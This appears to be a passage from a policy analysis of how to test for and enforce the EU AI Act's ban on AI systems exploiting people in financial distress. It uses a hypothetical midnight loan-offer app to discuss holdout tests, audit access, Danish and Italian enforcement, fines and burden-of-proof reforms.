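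*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that a user's stated income made no significant difference to how three models performed on a test of emotional reasoning. It added an income above $200,000, between $15,000 and $200,000, or below $15,000 to ten user profiles. Ten profiles is a small sample, and understanding emotions is a different task from recommending a purchase. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues studied real conversations. Where the salary a model recommended differed significantly between social groups, the gap averaged about $360, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did.

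A conversation about overdue rent may change what a chatbot recommends even if the chatbot never infers that the user is poor. Asking it whether the user is poor is therefore a weak test of exploitation. *DAIQ* (2025) asks models to guess the socioeconomic status of people who have written neutral questions, and counts declining as the right response. It does not measure whether such a guess affects a model's ordinary answers.

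Giving rich and poor users identical answers can also be harmful, and a paired test that only looks for differences between those answers would miss the harm. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated financial and health advice from three chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. Without information about the user, it rated the advice at about 5, or "safe". When it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The researchers did not validate these ratings against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

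### A holdout test for harm

The tests described so far concern how a system chooses and what it offers, but the AI Act's ban also requires actual or likely harm. A holdout test randomly withholds an offer from some of the people selected for it. The firm in the loan-offer example could split its 1,500 selected users into two groups, each with 300 distressed users and 450 others. After three months the auditor counts how many people in each group missed a rent, utility or other household payment. Repayments to the app should not count, because only borrowers can miss them.

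| Users | Missed a payment, with offer | Missed a payment, without offer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 105 of 300 (35%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Others | 27 of 450 (6%) | 27 of 450 (6%) | 0 points (−3 to 3) |

The standard error of the difference among distressed users is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 300 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 300) ≈ 0.037,

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction.

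The offer was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. The best estimate is that the offer caused 30 of the 300 distressed users to miss a payment they would have made without it. Without the holdout, the auditor would have seen only that 35 per cent of distressed recipients and 6 per cent of other recipients missed a payment. Attributing the whole 29-point gap to the offer would nearly triple the estimate of its effect, because 19 points of the gap also appear among people who received no offer.

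The offer may still harm the other users, since the interval allows for an increase of up to 3 points. A firm could exploit this uncertainty by running a small test and reporting no significant harm. A test would need about 3,400 distressed users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 28 per cent.

Missed payments are also only a rough measure of harm. Paying a phone bill three days late is far less serious than falling two months behind on rent, which can lead to eviction. To show significant harm under the AI Act, an authority would need to know which payments people missed, how much they owed and what happened next.

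The test provides less evidence of material distortion. The offer must have changed what some people did, because a message that everyone ignored would hardly have caused missed payments. But discounts and helpful reminders also change behaviour, and material distortion under the Act requires an effect that undermines free choice. Sending a third group the same offer at noon would show how much of the effect comes from the midnight timing. Asking borrowers a month later whether they would take the loan again would help show whether they had acted against their own interests. A court would still have to decide whether a person who needed money by morning had made a free choice.

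The test also does not establish that the loan was unfair, because it does not compare the fee with the lender's costs and counts only one kind of outcome. Some recipients may have used the €100 to avoid a larger overdraft charge. To find the loan unfair, an American authority would have to weigh such benefits against the missed payments and show that borrowers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

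### Who can run the tests

Most of these tests need information or control that only the firm has:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Check of the data | The data columns, and ideally users whose finances are known |
| Targeting ratio | Selection records and distress labels |
| Probe, removal or steering | Distress labels, the model's activations and the ability to change them |
| Feature attribution | The ability to run the model on altered inputs |
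| Paired personas | Ordinary access to a chatbot |
| Holdout test | Distress labels, control over who gets offers and records of what happened afterwards |

Strümke and colleagues note that researchers usually have neither the models nor the labelled data, and that only public authorities can demand access. Journalists can test a chatbot by posing as a tenant with overdue rent, but to test a lending app they would need accounts with months of convincing wages, bills and late-night balance checks.

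#### Finding out who is in distress

Strümke and colleagues consider data sets of people labelled as vulnerable too risky to create, store and use. To label mental illness, a platform would have to ask its users about it. But a lender can build rough labels for financial vulnerability from the records it already has of overdrafts, returned payments and arrears.

The auditor must identify distressed people from records that date from before the offer. If the auditor labels people as distressed because they missed a payment afterwards, the loan itself will have caused some of those missed payments. Labels based on arrears also miss people who keep up their payments by skipping meals or borrowing from family.

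A small survey can fill some of these gaps. Suppose 500 randomly chosen users answer and 50 of them are in distress. If the app selected 30 of the 50 and 45 of the other 450, the ratio of the two selection rates is again 6, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 9. An independent body could match the answers with the firm's selection records and publish only the totals, so the firm never learns who reported distress. However, people in the worst distress may be the least likely to reply.

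Model C avoids the need to label every user, but a model that can find people in distress is also useful to a predatory lender. Strümke and colleagues ask who should build such models, who should be trusted to use them, and whether a trained model itself contains sensitive information. They still argue for developing such models because they think models that identify vulnerable people by accident or in secret carry a far greater risk of abuse.

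The alternative is synthetic data, meaning invented users whose behaviour follows descriptions of the condition. This protects real people, but the test can find only the patterns that its designers included. If every invented distressed user checks their balance at night, the auditor will learn how the app's model responds to night-time checks, but not that it also responds to cash withdrawals on payday. Probes succeed on role-played conversations but do poorly on real ones, which suggests that invented users may also be too easy to recognise.

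#### Firms that tune to the test

A firm that knows how an auditor will measure it can improve its results without changing much else. It can lower its targeting ratio by sending more offers to financially comfortable users, or train a chatbot on published test personas. It can delete the direction that a simple probe detects while the same information remains in a more complicated form. An auditor can respond by keeping some personas secret, changing the definition of distress between audits and drawing selection records from dates the firm did not choose in advance.

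Holdout tests are harder to manipulate if the firm has to register its plan before the test starts. The plan should state the main outcome, the group sizes and the length of the follow-up. Otherwise the firm could measure ten outcomes over several periods and report only one that looks harmless.

#### The ethics of the experiment

Even if an auditor suspects that an offer harms people in distress, a holdout test that sends it to 300 of them exposes fewer people to harm than the firm's original plan to send it to all 600. By the test's estimate, the offer would have caused 60 people to miss a payment under that plan, compared with 30 during the test. This argument does not apply to a new offer that nobody would otherwise have received.

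Withholding an offer can also hurt someone, such as a user who would have used the loan to avoid a €35 overdraft charge. In the loan-offer example, these users could still open the app and ask for the loan, which limits the harm. The auditor should set a rule for stopping the test early if harm becomes clear.

Consent is more difficult. Strümke and colleagues recall the dispute over a 2014 experiment on emotional contagion among Facebook users, after which the journal that published the study issued an expression of concern. Telling the app's users that the timing of offers is under study might change how they respond, but the firm could ask for consent in general terms when they sign up and let them opt out.

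An auditor may not need to run a new experiment. If the firm chose the hours of some past offers at random, the auditor can use its records to compare users who received offers at midnight with those who received them at noon, and only has to find out which of them later fell behind on the rent.

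## Enforcing the bans

A lender has little reason to publish records showing that its midnight offers lead to missed rent payments. An authority can compel the lender to hand them over, but the AI Act's powers to do this took effect later than its ban.

### When the ban became enforceable

The European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the rules on enforcing the prohibitions apply, yet the Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025. Both dates are right, because Article 113 of the Act sets different dates for different chapters:

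- Since 2 February 2025, providers and deployers have had to obey the prohibitions in Article 5.
- Since 2 August 2025, the chapters on governance and penalties have applied. Member states had to name their authorities and set rules on fines by then.
- Since 2 August 2026, most of the remaining chapters have applied, including Chapter IX, which contains the powers of investigation and the right to complain.

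A lender that used AI to exploit benefit claimants in March 2025 broke the law, but no authority could fine it under the Act. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people could still ask a national court to apply the ban and order a firm to stop. From August 2025 member states could punish breaches, but their inspectors needed powers from national law, and many countries were not ready to use those powers. In May 2026, nine months after the deadline, the Commission noted that member states were still designating authorities.

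*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not change these three dates or the wording of Article 5(1)(b). It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. The two bans it added to Article 5, on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Commission had concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover such images, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The same reasoning limits how far the exploitation ban protects people in money trouble, since an AI system can harm them without changing their behaviour.

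### Who investigates

The national market surveillance authority handles most cases. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) is the authority for the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, among others, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The Danish data protection authority supervises two other bans.

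The Act normally makes the financial supervisor responsible for enforcement when regulated financial institutions use high-risk systems in their financial services. A model that scores creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that only times advertisements is not. One lender could therefore answer to the financial supervisor for its credit-scoring model and to a digital agency, which may have little experience of consumer credit, for its advertising model.

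The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, by the same company or group that developed the model. It has the same authority over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a company runs a chatbot on its own language model and earns a commission for recommending the app in the loan-offer example, the AI Office would investigate the chatbot, while national authorities would remain responsible for the lender's timing model. A national authority that suspects that the chatbot breaks a ban can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has four months to say whether it will act.

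Under Article 85 of the Act, any person or organisation that has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to compensation.

Finding the right authority can also be difficult. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and lacked a complaint route. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the Danish act covers only the prohibitions in Article 5, so the report probably concerned the rules that had just begun to apply.

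### What an authority can demand

The Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. They can also obtain a high-risk system's source code, but only to check whether the system meets the technical requirements for its class, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved inconclusive. These powers do not cover the app's timing model, because it is not high-risk. The Act therefore gives an authority stronger rights of access to an ordinary credit-scoring system than to a system that may be illegal.

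For the timing model, the authority has to rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which the AI Act extends to all AI systems. It lets inspectors demand relevant documents, data and technical information, and access to embedded software where they need it to judge compliance. They can also arrive unannounced, obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. The firm might dispute whether a model on its own servers counts as embedded software. But inspectors may not need the code, since records of who received which offer, and when, are better evidence of targeting.

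The European Union's 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office order a company to explain its system and to keep all data relevant to an investigation. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The duty to keep data matters for a model that retrains itself every week, because the version that sent the suspicious offers may no longer exist by the time an inspector asks for it.

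### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. The difference is large:

| Lender | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | €20 million | €1.4 million | €1.4 million |
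| Just above that size class | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

The 2026 regulation extended the "whichever is lower" rule to companies in the second row, which it calls small mid-caps, but only for the Act's two lower tiers of fines. A small mid-cap that breaches Article 5 therefore still faces the full €35 million. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the change as if it covered fines in general.

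Authorities must weigh the circumstances of each case, including how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, what the firm gained and whether it acted intentionally or negligently.

The lower limit may be too small to deter a small lender. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to test its model, testing and correcting any harm had an expected cost of €170,000, and an authority had a 10 per cent chance of discovering harm that the firm left in place. If the fine cannot exceed €1.4 million, never testing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.1 × €1.4 million = €42,000. The chance of discovery would have to exceed about 40 per cent for testing to be cheaper.

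### The first enforcement actions

PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* reports that Denmark became the first member state to pass a law implementing the AI Act, on 8 May 2025. The government had introduced the bill on 26 February, and it was to take effect on 2 August, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). The speech introducing the bill in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, listed powers to demand information, carry out inspections, publish selected decisions and issue temporary bans. An earlier draft on Folketinget's website also let inspectors carry out technical examinations and bring in independent experts.

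Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing. The agency's summary of the announcement doesn't name the ban it checked or give the result. A telemarketing company might breach several of the bans the agency supervises, for example by manipulating the people it calls or by using software to read the emotions of its own staff. The inspections are therefore evidence that supervision has begun, but not that anyone has tested the ban on exploitation.

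In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a startup whose software inferred employees' stress levels from workplace chat messages. The authority imposed no fine. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) describes the warning as one of the first European enforcement actions to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act. The case is relevant because the software inferred distress from ordinary messages, but it concerned employees' stress, not customers' finances. Neither the Danish nor the Italian action is a known precedent for applying Article 5(1)(b) to a lender.

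The European Commission's May 2026 review of the prohibitions had little enforcement to draw on. The Commission expects a more substantial evaluation to be possible only after more experience, and has asked market surveillance authorities to consider whether Article 5 deals adequately with harmful uses. Its next review is due in 2026. The incidents it used as evidence came mostly from media reports, a weakness that more time may not correct, because a journalist is far more likely to hear about a deepfake than about a suspiciously timed loan offer. If authorities wait for incidents to appear in a database built from media reports, they will probably miss most exploitation of this kind.

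The first major test of the Act may have nothing to do with consumers. The Commission refused to say which incidents had prompted an extraordinary meeting on AI safety. Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents, som EU i al hemmelighed er ved* (2026) then reported that two cases could become that test. Investigating a small lender would compete with such cases for expert staff, at least at EU level.

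### Investigating the loan-offer app

The tenant is unlikely to start the case, because a single midnight message does not look like part of a pattern. A debt adviser who sees many clients might notice the pattern. Suppose an adviser looks through the phones of 40 clients, with their permission, and finds that 31 received loan offers after midnight in the week before payday. This is enough to start asking questions, but it does not show targeting, because the adviser sees only people in financial trouble, and better-off users may have received the same messages. A former employee could provide better evidence, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

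The authority should first tell the firm to preserve its records, including old versions of the model. It can then request evidence for each condition of the ban:

| What the authority must show | What it requests | What the firm may answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system chose the offers | A description of the model and its optimisation target | An employee wrote the timing rule by hand |
| The system exploited a specific economic situation | Offer records with times, scores, balances and sources of income | Being short before payday is not a specific situation |
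| The offers materially distorted behaviour | Results of past trials at different hours | People needed the money anyway |
| Significant harm followed or was likely | Records of repeat loans, returned payments and complaints | The fee was €5 and the loan prevented a larger charge |

The authority can easily check the firm's first answer. The second is harder to overcome, but the authority can avoid much of the dispute by building its case around users who receive long-term benefits or have several overdue debts, because their situations fit the Commission's guidelines better. This case would leave out the warehouse worker with €14, but an order to change the timing model could still protect them. The firm's own trials may settle the dispute over the third answer.

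Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove for an app that charges €5. Someone who borrows before every payday pays €60 a year, compared with €1,040 for a year of weekly renewals in the rollover app. The authority would have to link the loans to something worse, such as eviction. The firm's records probably do not show this, so the authority would need a survey of borrowers or data from courts and debt advisers, as well as a comparison group.

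The outcome might depend on the country. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page leaflet, explains that harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people, but the Commission's guidelines require a significant effect on each individual. Small fees collected from many users might therefore count as serious harm by the leaflet's test but not by the Commission's. The leaflet also lists pressure, alongside manipulation and cheating, as a way a system can change behaviour, and it refers to "economic" conditions without requiring a specific situation. A leaflet carries little weight in court, but this one suggests that the agency may read the ban more broadly than the Commission does.

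A consumer authority would usually do better challenging the ordinary midnight offer under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive than under the AI Act, because it need not prove significant harm or even that the software counts as AI. It would still face the objection that the borrower was well informed. The AI Act is more useful against the rollover app and a software company that sells the timing model but never deals with consumers.

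### What happens after a breach

The people a firm exploited receive none of the fine it pays. Fines that the AI Office imposes, for example, go into the EU budget. A fine that comes years later may also be smaller than the firm's profit from the offers, particularly if the authority can count only the harm it proved.

An authority can also order the firm to correct the system or withdraw it from the market, generally within 15 working days. Withdrawal protects future customers quickly, but existing borrowers still owe their debts. It also removes any harmless functions that use the same model, such as bill reminders, so correction may be better where the authority can check it.

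The AI Act does not list deleting the model as a separate remedy, though an authority might require it as a corrective measure, and the FTC has required it in American privacy settlements. Deletion achieves little if the firm keeps the same data and the same optimisation target. In the earlier training example, a new model learned from a single round of offers to favour users who checked their balance at night. An order should therefore require the firm to change the target or restrict its use of the data, and an independent body should keep a copy of the old model as evidence.

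The AI Office can settle a case by making a company's promises binding. The company might agree, for instance, to stop sending credit offers to people with a recent returned payment. If the company breaks the agreement, the office can reopen the case. A settlement could help borrowers much sooner than a contested decision. But the office would close the case without finding a breach, so borrowers would have no finding to cite in court and other lenders would learn less about what the law prohibits.

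The AI Act contains no right to compensation, so borrowers who want their money back need to rely on another law. A 2019 amendment to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to give consumers remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many people. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that such collective actions can enforce, and under the 2026 regulation this has applied since 27 July 2026. Collective action may let borrowers share the cost of proof, but their right to damages still has to come from consumer law or national law.

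Compensation for anything beyond the fee is hard to win because each recipient must prove that the offer caused the loss. In the earlier holdout test, 105 distressed recipients missed a household payment, and the offer accounted for about 30 of them, assuming that it helped nobody else to pay. Any one of the 105 could therefore show only a 29 per cent chance that the offer was to blame, too low for a court that requires a claim to be more likely true than false. An authority acting against the firm could rely on the 30 cases without identifying them.

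### Making exploitation easier to prove

Legislators could shift part of the burden of proof to the firm. EU equality law already works this way. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that it did not discriminate. A similar rule for lending might apply once an authority shows that an app sends distressed users far more midnight offers than it sends others with the same demand for credit, and that most of the distressed users soon borrow again. The firm would then have to show that the offers do no significant harm. This makes sense because the firm chose the system and holds most of the evidence.

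The main objection to the presumption is that a fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover resembles a criminal penalty, and a company should not have to prove its innocence. Legislators could meet this objection by applying the presumption only to orders and refunds, and requiring the authority to prove every condition before imposing a fine. A second objection is that a small lender may have too few customers for a reliable test, and so be unable to prove that its offers are harmless even if they are. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume causation in some claims for damages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states failed to agree.

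Mandatory holdout records would address the lack of evidence more directly. Each lender would run a permanent holdout test, withholding a small share of its offers, and keep the results. The records would be easy to create, since the software already decides who gets an offer. But if a lender selected 600 distressed users and withheld 5 per cent of the offers, the comparison group would have only 30 people. If 35 per cent of those who received offers missed payments, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not, the 95 per cent interval around the 10-point difference would extend about 16 points each way. It would include zero, so the test could not show that the offers caused harm. If twelve such lenders pooled their records, the interval would shrink to about 5 points each way, which would be enough to show the harm.

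Pooled records can show that a type of offer is harmful, but not which lender caused the harm. They also require lenders to keep sensitive information about people's finances for longer, and a lender can profit from a harmful offer while the data accumulate. A regulator could limit the record-keeping duty to lenders above a certain size and have an independent body hold the combined data without names.

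Another option is to judge the system's safeguards instead of its effects, as under the new bans on sexual images. A provider can breach those bans if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. The authority does not have to prove significant harm. Under a similar rule, a lender would have to prevent its model from concentrating offers on people in distress. But some people in distress benefit from a loan offer, while almost nobody has a legitimate use for non-consensual sexual images. Without a harm test, the rule would also forbid helpful offers.

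A flat ban would be the easiest rule to enforce. For example, the law could forbid unsolicited credit offers between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., or within 30 days of a returned payment. An inspector could find breaches by comparing two columns of timestamps, without examining the model or anyone's state of mind. But the rule would inconvenience night-shift workers, who may prefer messages at 3 a.m., and a model could evade it by sending offers at 7:01 a.m. A ban on using account data to time credit advertising would be harder to evade, but inspectors would have to examine the model's data.

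Lenders would argue that these rules give them a reason to avoid poor customers, since a lender with no distressed users cannot target them and needs no records to show that it hasn't. Whether lenders would drop these customers depends on how much of their profit comes from the banned offers. Suppose a customer costs €15 a year to serve. After losses on bad debts, the customer brings in €12 a year from loans they ask for and €10 from loans that follow midnight offers, so the lender earns €7. If it can no longer send the offers, it loses €3 a year on this customer and will probably raise its fee or close the account. If it closes the account, the customer also loses access to the loans they would have asked for.

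If the loans that customers ask for bring in €18 instead of €12, the lender still earns €3 without the midnight offers and has no reason to leave. A legislator could ask lenders for these figures before choosing a rule, but the figures would not show whether the customer is better off with the app. In Allcott and colleagues' model, a ban on payday loans hurts borrowers, but limits on repeat borrowing can help them. If a lender can afford to serve poor customers only by prompting them to borrow again, its departure may help some of them and hurt others.
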